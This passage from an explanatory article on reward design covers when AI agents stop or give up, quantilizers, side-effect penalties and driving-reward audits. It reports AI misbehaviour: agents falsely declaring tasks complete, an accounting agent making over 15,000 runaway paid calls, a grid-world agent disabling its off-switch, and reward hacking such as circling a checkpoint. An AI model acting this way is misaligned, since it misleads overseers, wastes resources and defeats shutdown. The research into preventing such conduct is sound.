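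An agent that stops late in a run may be reacting to the evidence or just to how long the run has lasted. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues compared two groups of runs at the same step: those where the agent had judged every result useless, and those where it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that responds to an unbroken series of failures should stop more often in the first group. The four open models, working without help, stopped 2 to 11 percentage points less often in that group, perhaps because the earlier useful result in the second group gave them something to answer with.

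Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped, but mostly didn't make them stop based on the evidence. When the prompt stated the budget, the smaller models tended to answer on the last permitted action. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 actions moved those answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without increasing the number of correct answers. When calls carry no penalty, the stopping rule predicts that an agent that can still stop later will wait for the deadline. But the smaller models waited just as long when the prompt also stated a penalty of 0.05 per call, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The experiment tested only stating the penalty in the prompt, which informs the model of what the designer wants, and not adding it to the training reward, which would change the behaviour that training reinforces.

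The most reliable fix was to have the software remove every action except answering once the agent had judged five consecutive results useless. This raised average success across working and failing sources by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The threshold of five suited these tests because any source that recovered did so after at most three failures. If sources took longer to recover, the rule could make an agent give up just before a source started working again.

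Zhang and colleagues also tested Search-R1, which other researchers had trained to search using reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the final answer. When its source was failing, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. At the same step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer series of failures than after a shorter one. Rewarding the final answer had evidently not taught it to stop when the evidence called for it. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare Search-R1 with the same model before training, so their results can't show whether the reward made it more persistent.

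### Showing evidence before declaring success

The reward for honest stopping must also exceed the expected reward for falsely claiming success. If success earns 1 point and the designer's checks accept 30% of false claims, a false claim earns 0.3 points on average, more than the 0.2 for an honest stop. Deducting 0.5 points whenever the checks catch a false claim lowers that average to 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, which makes honest stopping the better choice. The designer can also lower it by improving the checks.

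In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) proposes requiring an agent to show evidence before the software accepts its work as complete. The agent submits a certificate linking each part of its answer to a recorded tool result. A separate program checks that the result exists, that it concerns the right subject and dates, and that the agent's calculation gives the stated value. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

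Liu tested this on artificial data tasks that began in an unfinished state. The agents ended with an unsupported answer in none of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 under a controller that relied on a critic to judge completion. When runs that started with all the evidence are included, the agents reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 under the critic-based controller. The extra checking used about 4,650 more tokens per run and cost about a quarter of a cent.

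The certificate alone could make an agent persist for longer on an impossible task, because it will fail the check every time if it can't find the evidence. Liu treats being stuck as a separate decision, with its own rule about whether recovery is still possible. For coding agents, that rule could use the evidence in ImpasseBench, where a refused edit, the folder's ownership and a refused change of permissions together justify handing over the task.

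Without such checks, the software has to rely on the model's own account of its progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models label each message to a simulated customer with the current stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at only 5.8–11.5% of mid-task checkpoints, and most of their errors there named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was always right mid-task once the researchers removed a formatting wrapper from its replies, but it was right only 48.1% of the time at completion. Its errors at completion also named an earlier stage, so software that waited for it to declare the task complete could keep running after the work was finished. Models also declared tasks complete too early in some runs. In one, a model declared an internet problem solved at 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200.

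A report of failure also has to be useful to whoever takes over. In ImpasseBench, a language model graded the agents' escalation reports and rated 74.1% of them sufficient to act on. Nearly all identified the fault and the help the agent needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or tested. A designer who rewards honest stopping could make part of the reward depend on how complete that account is.

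### The accounting agent

An agent that keeps retrying without a limit can run up a large bill. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security firm, Mandiant. A financial-services company had assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupting live transactions. No attacker was involved. The bill was $50,000, a figure also given by Pogorelec (2026) in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

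Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, blames the lack of a hard limit that the software checks before each paid call. The agent made more than four calls a second at about $3.30 each, so a limit of 200 calls would have stopped it in under a minute, after it had spent about $670.

A spending alert would have come too late. Cloud logs record a call within minutes, but InfoQ (2026) reports that the call's cost appears in Amazon's billing data about a day later. Even a log-based alarm with a five-minute delay would have allowed at least 1,250 calls, costing about $4,200.

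Without a limit, the agent could keep spending, but that doesn't explain why it kept trying. Possible reasons include a faulty training reward, the operator's instructions, and a program that automatically restarted the agent after each error. Churchill's account doesn't describe how the developers trained the model, so the case isn't evidence of a faulty reward.

With a better reward, the agent would still have needed the spending limit. Even with the escalation tool, 6.7% of the blocked runs in ImpasseBench exhausted their budget, and a company that runs thousands of agents will see rare failures regularly. The limit alone might not have prevented harm, because the agent could write directly to the billing databases and disrupt transactions within its first 200 calls. Churchill recommends letting such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies.

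### Choosing between a reward, an action and a limit

The three remedies work at different points:

| Remedy | What ends the run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for honest stopping | The model's trained judgement of its chances | Can teach the model to abandon feasible work |
| Explicit stop action | The model's choice to use it | Some models ignore it |
| External limit | A fixed number of steps, calls or dollars | Ignores evidence and progress |

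An external limit can't replace the other two, because normal tasks vary in length. Chen and colleagues chose 80 steps because 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary one finished within that limit. Agents with a lasting fault had enough evidence after 7.5 steps on average, but a limit that low would cut off many agents that were making progress. The limit is better suited to capping the loss when everything else fails, while an explicit stop action lets the agent stop earlier and explain why.

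Adding a stop action requires no retraining, so a designer can try it first. If the model doesn't use it, a monitor or an enforced rule may help, as with Qwen and the search agents. Rewarding honest stopping could reduce the need for either, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested it. Chen and colleagues suggest using their labels for this kind of training in future work.

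Those labels would allow the designer to reward only justified stops. Suppose 5% of training tasks have a lasting fault, the agent would finish 90% of the others, and the average penalty for working is 0.05. If every stop earns 0.9, the agent does best to stop immediately on every task, because working has an expected reward of only 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.805. If a stop earns 0.9 only when the task has a lasting fault, stopping immediately has an expected reward of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the agent starts work. Once it has clear evidence of a lasting fault, the expected reward is nearly 0.9 for stopping and negative for continuing.

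Rewarding every stop is riskier still with GRPO, the training method that compares attempts at the same question. Suppose a full attempt succeeds 5% of the time and carries no penalty, while an honest stop earns only 0.02, so continuing is the better choice. In a group with six full attempts and two stops, there is a 74% chance that all six attempts fail. The two stops then have the highest rewards in the group, and each gets an advantage of 1.73, just as two correct answers would. The stops average about −0.36 in the remaining groups and about +1.2 overall, so training favours stopping even though it earns less. If the algorithm subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the stops average about −0.02, and training favours continuing, in line with the stopping rule.

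## Handling fixed targets and costs that nobody listed

An agent can also keep working after reaching a fixed target. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make a million paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain it has finished, because it may have miscounted or its records may be wrong. If nothing else counts toward its goal, recounting is always better than stopping, and so is gathering resources for a more reliable count. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, makes the same argument about ten paperclips, since the size of the target doesn't matter.

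Suppose an agent scores 1 if the paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, and it is 99.9% confident that they exist. A recount that raises its confidence to 99.99% adds 0.0009 to its expected score. The recount is worth doing if it has no penalty, but not if it has a penalty of 0.001.

A small cost is enough to make the agent stop because the gains shrink quickly. If each recount cuts the remaining chance of failure to a tenth, the second adds 0.00009 to the chance of success and the third adds 0.000009. At a cost of one millionth per recount, the agent stops after three. At one billionth, it stops after six. But the cost has to apply to every way of becoming more certain, or the agent will switch to one without a cost, such as installing new cameras.

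Soares (2017) makes a similar argument in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, using the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares notes that the broom's objective looks modest, because extra buckets earn no extra points. The broom still keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares blames both the terms that Mickey left out of the objective and the attempt to maximize the expected score. If the objective included flood damage, a gain of a thousandth in the chance of success would rarely justify a flood.

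### When a finished job still leaves something to gain

The argument depends on whether the agent can act on the result of a recount. Counting doesn't create paperclips, and on average it doesn't raise the agent's confidence that it has enough. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a shortfall and a recount would detect 90% of shortfalls. With probability 0.0009, the recount finds one and confidence falls to zero. Otherwise confidence rises to about 0.9999, so the average is still 0.999. The recount raises the chance of meeting the target by 0.0009 only if the agent can make the missing paperclips.

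A deadline removes the reason to recount after it passes. If the goal is a million paperclips by Friday, a recount on Saturday can't improve the result. But the agent may still take excessive precautions before Friday, and from Saturday on its reward function still needs a small penalty for activity, as the vacuum cleaner's does once the room is clean.

The argument also assumes that some doubt always remains. If the reward comes from a counter that the agent can read without error, the agent has nothing left to gain once the counter shows a million. But the counter is then a proxy, and tampering with it may be easier than making paperclips.

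A designer might instead ask for success with a probability of at least 99.9%. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that the agent could never be certain that it had reached that probability, so it would keep checking whether it had. This objection is weaker if the target refers to the agent's own estimate, which its software can read directly. The agent then has no reason to check further once the estimate reaches 99.9%, but it also has no reason to prefer modest plans.

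Bostrom's and Soares's arguments apply most directly to a planner that calculates exact probabilities. An agent that learns by trial and error may never notice such small gains in its success rate. Telling a success rate of 99.9% from one of 99.99% takes roughly 5,400 runs of each behaviour, even if a difference of two standard errors is enough. A trained agent that checks its work endlessly is more likely to have carried over a habit from tasks where checking increased its reward. The paperclip case shows that a finite target gives an agent no reason to stop, but not that every agent with such a target will seize resources.

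### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Satisficing means accepting any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. Suppose the broom's threshold is a 95% chance of a full cauldron. Carrying buckets until the cauldron looks full might succeed 97% of the time, carrying buckets and checking for leaks 99.9%, and diverting a river through the workshop 99.999%. All three plans pass. The threshold removes the incentive to prefer diverting the river but still allows it, so the choice depends on which plan the search reaches first.

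MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a related objection, that a satisficing agent might build a maximising agent to do its job, because that is a very effective way to pass a threshold.

A search that starts with simple plans and stops at the first acceptable one will plausibly find the buckets in most cases. The safety then comes from the order of the search, so a designer who relies on that order should specify it.

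### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers start from a base distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability. This might be how likely a person would be to choose each plan. The agent ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With q at 0.1, it picks from the top 10% of the distribution. With q at 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring plan in the distribution.

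Selecting from the top fraction q can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was. If D(a) is the base probability of plan a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability and c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has an expected hidden cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is.

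Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that people would choose floods the workshop, with a loss of 1,000 points, and the rest are harmless. In the worst case, the flooding plans have the highest scores:

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a flood | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 1% | 10 |
| Highest-scoring plan | 100% | 1,000 |

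This also answers the objection about building a maximiser, because a quantilizer will almost never fill a cauldron that way if people almost never would.

The protection depends on the base distribution. If one plan in 100 floods the workshop, an agent that picks from the top 1% may flood it every time. Under a very cautious base distribution, a plan that nobody would try has a probability of zero, so the agent can't choose it, however good it is. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

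Repeated choices weaken the bound. A 0.1% risk per choice becomes a 63% chance of at least one flood over 1,000 choices, compared with about 10% for the people whose choices form the base distribution. If the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the bounds multiply. With q at 0.1, a sequence of ten steps can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The designer can avoid this by ranking whole policies, but then needs a base distribution over them.

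### When imitation or optimisation is safer

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when a quantilizer has the best guarantee. In Carey's model, true performance is the written reward U plus a hidden part I, and human demonstrations supply the base distribution. The demonstrators may make mistakes that the written reward misses, but their hidden loss averages at most k. If I is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least

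(its expected written reward) − k/q

and no other strategy has a better guarantee. Adding a bonus for typical behaviour to the reward doesn't give the same protection, because the agent can still settle on one high-scoring action with an unlimited hidden loss.

If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Suppose a few demonstrated plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 points, and the same number have a hidden loss of 1,000. The hidden effects average to zero, so the demonstrations look safe. But a quantilizer that ranks plans by the written reward may discard the beneficial ones and keep the harmful ones.

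If the hidden loss can't exceed a known amount c but hidden benefits are unlimited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain optimisation. Imitation is worth at least the average written reward minus k, and optimisation is worth at least the highest written reward minus c.

*When to use quantilization* lists conditions a real task would have to meet. Performing somewhat better than people must be enough. The written reward and the demonstrations together must contain everything important, and the agent must not make rare, hugely beneficial outcomes less frequent. The written reward must also rise steeply enough among fairly common plans to make departing from imitation worthwhile.

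Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. A car between two hills earned reward for being far to the right rather than for reaching the finish. A one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, so it learned to fall over. In a pinball game, the player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as undesirable. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring human runs, out of 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

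Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three games and did badly on true performance, and the quantilizers beat it each time. Compared with plain imitation, the one-legged robot did substantially better when it imitated only the top 1% of runs, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. A shortage of data may explain the poor result there, since the top 10% of 380 runs is only 38 examples. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and a neural network that learns from a few runs only approximates one.

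### Penalising changes to the surroundings

A side-effect penalty leaves the agent free to choose unusual plans but deducts points for disturbing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state after the agent acts, and s′ is a baseline state for comparison, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far s departs from s′, and β is the weight on the penalty. A suitable β lets an agent break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large, but not break a vase to save two steps.

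One simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N states x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives a lower value to states that take longer to reach.

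Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which need not resemble the intended one. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could earn on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The reward becomes

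R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Both methods assume that damage usually interferes with many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase, probably including the designer's real goal.

Suppose a robot can cross a room directly, breaking a vase, or go around it. The task reward is 9 for the direct route and 7 for the detour. The robot can be on the left or the right and the vase can be intact or broken, so there are four states, all reachable at the start. Breaking the vase leaves two reachable, so the relative reachability penalty is 2/4, or 0.5, while the detour has no penalty. For attainable utility, the example has two auxiliary goals, displaying the vase and reaching a charger. If the robot does nothing, it could earn 8 on the first and 10 on the second. After the direct route it could earn 0 and 10, and after the detour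 8 and 9.

| Route | Task reward | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, breaking the vase | 9 | 0.5 | 8/18 = 0.44 |
| Around the vase | 7 | 0 | 1/18 = 0.06 |

The robot takes the detour if β is above 4 in the first method or λ is above about 5.1 in the second, and neither method requires anyone to list vases as a cost.

Relative reachability penalizes each additional broken vase less than the one before. Each vase in the room doubles the number of states, and each breakage halves the number the robot can still reach. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. The total penalty grows with the damage, but a robot that has broken nine vases has almost no reason to spare the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could correct this but would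 bring back some of the work of listing costs.

Both penalties count only costs that change what the agent can do later. A vacuum cleaner that makes noise at night leaves every state as reachable as before, so neither penalty counts the annoyance. The penalties also work only if the agent's description of the world includes the thing it damages. If the robot's map shows the vase as empty floor, no set of goals defined on that map will protect the vase.

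Attainable utility preservation can discourage pointless movement. Each move slightly changes how soon the agent could achieve its auxiliary goals and so incurs a penalty, while doing nothing incurs none. A vacuum cleaner in a clean room would therefore do better to stay put. Relative reachability without discounting wouldn't help, because the vacuum cleaner can always move back.

### What counts as doing nothing

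The choice of baseline can lead an agent to cause harm that it would otherwise have avoided:

| Baseline | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt, because a customer would eat it and change the starting state |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a belt, collects the reward, then puts it back to break |
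| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | A driving agent has no penalty for spilling coffee, because doing nothing would crash the car |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the first two failures in small grid worlds, on a scale where 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 is the best performance. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting state as the baseline, but close to 1 with the other two baselines. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but several penalties that used never having acted as the baseline scored 0. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so these penalties applied at every step while the vase was intact, and the agent put it back.

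The stepwise baseline, which skips only the latest action, avoids this by penalising each change once. It passed both tests, as well as one in which the agent could push a box into a corner. In that test, relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1, while the simple measure of getting back to the baseline scored 0.

These results are averages over 20 training runs, and they depend on how the researchers chose β. For each penalty, they tried eight values and kept the one with the best true performance, which includes the side effects. A real designer couldn't choose β this way, since it requires measuring the side effects, and a designer who could measure them could penalise them directly.

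Turner and colleagues compared versions of the two methods on five similar tasks. Attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline passed all five. It used 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards, though five rewards were enough in a separate test. An earlier form of relative reachability, which used the never-acted baseline, passed three tasks, and ordinary learning passed two.

One of the five tasks shows why the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. The agent is about to be shut down unless it disables an off-switch. Disabling the switch lets it achieve far more than it could if it were shut down, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. The agent disabled the switch when only losses were penalised, but not when gains were penalised too. However, penalising gains also penalises useful improvements. A robot that repairs a broken lift makes many more goals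 attainable, and the formula treats this like damage of the same size.

A penalty that looks only one step ahead can also understate delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount of 0.996. Disabling the switch is then worth 250 points. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch one step later, which is worth 249, so the penalty records a difference of only 1. To find the full effect, the agent has to compare what happens when each choice is followed by several more steps of inaction, which requires a model of the world. The version without such a model failed this task.

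Even this doesn't solve the driving problem, because doing nothing on a winding road leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline for a driver, but say that such a default is hard to define for every task. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for an agent that runs a power station or gives medicine, since stopping abruptly may be the most harmful thing it could do.

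A side-effect penalty can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In Turner and colleagues' tasks, reaching the goal ends the run and earns 1 point. Once the run ends, no auxiliary goal is attainable, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1 and the total for finishing is 1 − λ. At the researchers' usual λ of 0.67, finishing earns 0.33 points. If λ is above 1, finishing loses points and the agent never finishes. The designer can prevent this by increasing the reward for finishing or by starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent completes the task.

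Exact relative reachability also scales poorly because it compares pairs of states. A room with 20 objects, each in one of two conditions, has more than a million states and about a trillion pairs. Attainable utility preservation is more practical because it needs only one value estimate per auxiliary goal, but the evidence in these two studies comes entirely from small grids.

### The same penalty on a language model

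Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents. They replaced the auxiliary rewards with overseers, which can be smaller language models that give each proposed action a score. If overseer i gives action a the score qᵢ(a) and the baseline action the score qᵢ(a₀), the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

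U(a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U is the main model's own rating of the action. The overseers don't have to agree on what is best, because any large difference from the baseline counts against an action.

The method also adjusts λ during use. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed harm, α is the average harm the designer will accept and η is a step size. This is the same kind of update used for the multiplier that enforces a limit on a robot's energy use, but here it changes only the rule for choosing among the model's proposals and leaves the model's weights fixed.

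One test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for matters such as harm and honesty. These games have no action for doing nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

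| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Accepted rate of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Accepted rate of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Accepted rate of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With an accepted rate of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than with no penalty and earned about the same reward. Differences in reward between neighbouring rows are often no larger than the variation between runs.

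Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm falls to the accepted rate in the long run if the baseline action is harmless and a high enough λ makes the agent choose it. The guarantee is loose for short runs. If the agent became safe at a λ of 0.8, the formula would still allow a violation rate of 14% after 100 steps with an accepted rate of 5%. They add that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average and corrects itself only after harm occurs.

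The test doesn't show whether such penalties can catch costs that nobody listed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, in separate calls, using the benchmark's categories. Those counts determined both the baseline action and the updates to λ, so the harms were listed from the start. A stricter test would leave one category out of the counts and the overseers' instructions, then measure whether the agent still avoided violations in that category.

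### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent considers several possible true rewards and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right is high if the written reward leads to behaviour that also scores highly under the candidate true reward in the training environment. The designer's choice therefore gives information about situations in that environment, but little about anything that never appeared there.

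Suppose a designer develops a cleaning robot in a house without vases and writes a reward that doesn't mention them. The robot considers two possibilities: breaking a vase carries no penalty, or it carries a penalty of 10 points. Both fit the written reward equally well, so if they start at 50% each, they stay there. In a new house, driving through a vase would save two steps, worth 2 points. The expected penalty is 5 points, so the robot goes around, whereas a robot that took the written reward literally would drive through.

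The result depends on which possibilities the designer includes. If the robot also considered it equally likely that breaking a vase earns 10 points, the expected value of breaking one would be zero and the shortcut would again look best. The robot therefore needs either prior knowledge that breakage is usually bad or a rule that gives extra weight to the worst plausible reward. If it were too cautious, it would avoid every unfamiliar object, including some it has to touch to do its job.

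Krakovna and colleagues identify a more basic limit. The method assumes the written reward is right for the training environment. If the training house had contained a vase on the shortest route, a reward that omitted vases would have led the robot to break it. The robot would then conclude that the designer probably doesn't mind broken vases, when in fact the designer had forgotten about them.

A designer who watches the training might notice the broken vase and correct the reward. Turner and colleagues consider such corrections a normal part of design, but they recommend their penalty because a correction can't restore broken equipment. The penalty could complement inverse reward design. Inverse reward design helps in unfamiliar situations, and the penalty can limit irreversible damage while the designer is still finding mistakes in familiar ones.

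### Language models with limits in their instructions

A designer can also describe a limited goal to a language model in words. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether models keep to such goals over many steps. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, controlled four simple simulations by replying with numbers. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps per simulation. At every step, it received the current state, its past actions and a separate reward for each objective.

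In one simulation, the model harvests a renewable resource. Taking 5 units per step from a full stock of 20 lets the stock recover completely, which yields 500 units over 100 steps. Taking everything at every step yields only 119. In two other simulations, the model must keep one or two quantities near a target, as a body regulates its temperature. Each unit the model adds earns 1 point, but whenever the level is more than 10 units above the target, the model loses 10 points per step for every unit above the target. Overshooting by 20 units therefore earns 20 points once and loses about 1,550 before the level drifts back.

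The fourth simulation has two objectives with diminishing returns. The totals start at 110 and 120, and the model can add up to 10 units per step. Adding all 10 to the smaller total earns 8.7 points, while adding them to the larger one earns 8.0 and loses 9 for imbalance. If the model keeps favouring the larger total, the tenth step earns 4.7 points and loses 54.

The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted. Some runs succeeded throughout, but in others the models pushed a quantity far past its target, neglected one objective while maximising the other, or fell into repetitive patterns. GPT-4o mini sometimes made the opposite mistake with the renewable resource, letting the stock grow to its maximum and then harvesting too little.

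The models could correctly add nothing and wait when they had one target, but they had trouble doing so with two, even though the targets were independent.

In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta tested whether the runaway behaviour known from reinforcement learning also occurs in language models. The behaviour looks similar, but the cause is probably different. A reinforcement learner that overshoots may be following its reward correctly, whereas these models lost reward by overshooting. The experiment also didn't train the models on the rewards, which appeared only as text. It therefore provides evidence that stating a limit doesn't reliably make a model keep to it, but little evidence about the effects of training on a bounded reward.

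Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were copying their own earlier actions. That would explain why failures followed a successful start and why some were pointless oscillations. The simulations don't require any memory of past steps, so running them again without the history would test the explanation. If the models then kept to their targets, a designer could prevent the drift by showing the model only the current state. The study is better evidence that such drift can happen than of how often current models would show it, because the researchers identified failures partly by reading the logs and both models are far behind those of late 2026.

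## Testing a reward function before and after training

A designer can find many of these faults before training by imagining a few contrasting runs, ranking them from best to worst and calculating the reward for each. If the reward function ranks two of them in the opposite order, it favours behaviour that the designer doesn't want.

The list of runs should include one that finishes the task, one that idles until the time limit, one that repeats a rewarded action, one that quits at once and one that fails quickly. All of them should start from the same state. Pairs of runs that differ in a single cost are also useful. For example, if a run that scrapes a wall while finishing the task earns as much as one that finishes without scraping it, the reward function leaves out the damage.

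### A robot and a checkpoint

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal, which ends the run, and loses 0.1 points per step. If it crashes, the run also ends and it loses 1 more point. The robot gets 0.5 points whenever it passes a checkpoint near the start, and it can circle past the checkpoint every four steps. It can also quit. Runs last at most 1,000 steps, and there is no discounting.

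The table lists five runs in the designer's order of preference. The first two columns of scores are for a goal 20 steps away, and the last is for a goal 150 steps away.

| Run | Reward as written | Checkpoint pays once | Checkpoint pays once, distant goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 8 | 8 | −5 |
| Quit at step one | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Idle to the limit | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Circle to the limit | 25 | −99.5 | −99.5 |
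| Crash at step two | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Each lap earns 125 points at the checkpoint and loses 100 for the steps, a net gain of 25, so circling repeatedly scores higher than finishing. Rewarding the checkpoint only once removes the incentive to circle.

The reward function has another fault when the goal is distant. Finishing scores 10 − 15 = −5, and crashing scores higher because it ends the run before the step costs add up. A crash penalty above 4.8 points would make crashing worse than finishing, but the robot still wouldn't finish, because quitting scores −0.1. Finishing beats quitting only if the goal is worth more than 14.9 points.

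Crashing also scores above idling in every column. This doesn't affect the best policy as long as the robot can finish or quit, but a half-trained robot that mostly wanders until the limit could learn to crash instead. The crash penalty must exceed 99.8 points for crashing to score below idling. With 20 points for the goal, a crash penalty of 100 and a checkpoint that gives its reward only once, the only pair still in the wrong order is circling and idling, which differ by half a point and both score far below quitting.

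Comparing single runs leaves out risk. With the goal 20 steps away, the revised reward gives 18 points for finishing and −100.2 for crashing at step two. If the robot finishes with probability p and otherwise crashes, trying is worth

18p − 100.2(1 − p)

The expected reward for trying equals the −0.1 for quitting when p, the probability of avoiding a crash, is about 0.85. The reward function therefore favours trying even if up to about 15% of attempts end in a crash. A designer who would accept crashes in only 1% of attempts needs a crash penalty of about 1,800 points.

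The designer should also repeat the calculation with the discount factor γ used in training. With γ at 0.99, the original reward gives 6.4 points for finishing in 20 steps and 2.3 for circling, so the loop is no longer the better choice. But with γ at 0.999, finishing gives 7.8 points and circling gives 15.7. A designer who tests only at 0.99 would miss the fault, and it would appear when someone raised the discount factor.

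### Driving rewards that preferred a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of test to published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 in detail, usually after writing to their authors for missing information. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the returns of both a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car a higher return.

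The next test measured how much risk the reward function tolerates. Suppose reaching the destination earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −50. Driving then scores the same as staying parked if there are five successful trips for every crash. Including the half trip that ends in the crash, the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per crash, or 55 kilometres if each trip is 10 kilometres.

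Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would rate a car as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

These tests belong to a list of eight checks:

| What to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
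| Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome | At least 13 of 19 publications |
| Two runs in the wrong order | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Too much tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes an agent can learn | None that were catastrophic, but one car always tried to stay in the centre of the track |
| Missing goals or costs | No count |
| The same outcome counted twice | No count |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
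| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 publications |

The first four checks identify flaws in the reward itself. The others are warnings that a designer should look more closely.

One objection is that a realistic crash penalty would stop an agent that is just learning to drive from driving at all, just as a large energy penalty can stop a robot from walking. Knox and colleagues accept this but suggest starting from a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a different problem, that checking by hand for every behaviour a reward might encourage is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. It calls for automatic checks.

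### Turning the ranking into a score
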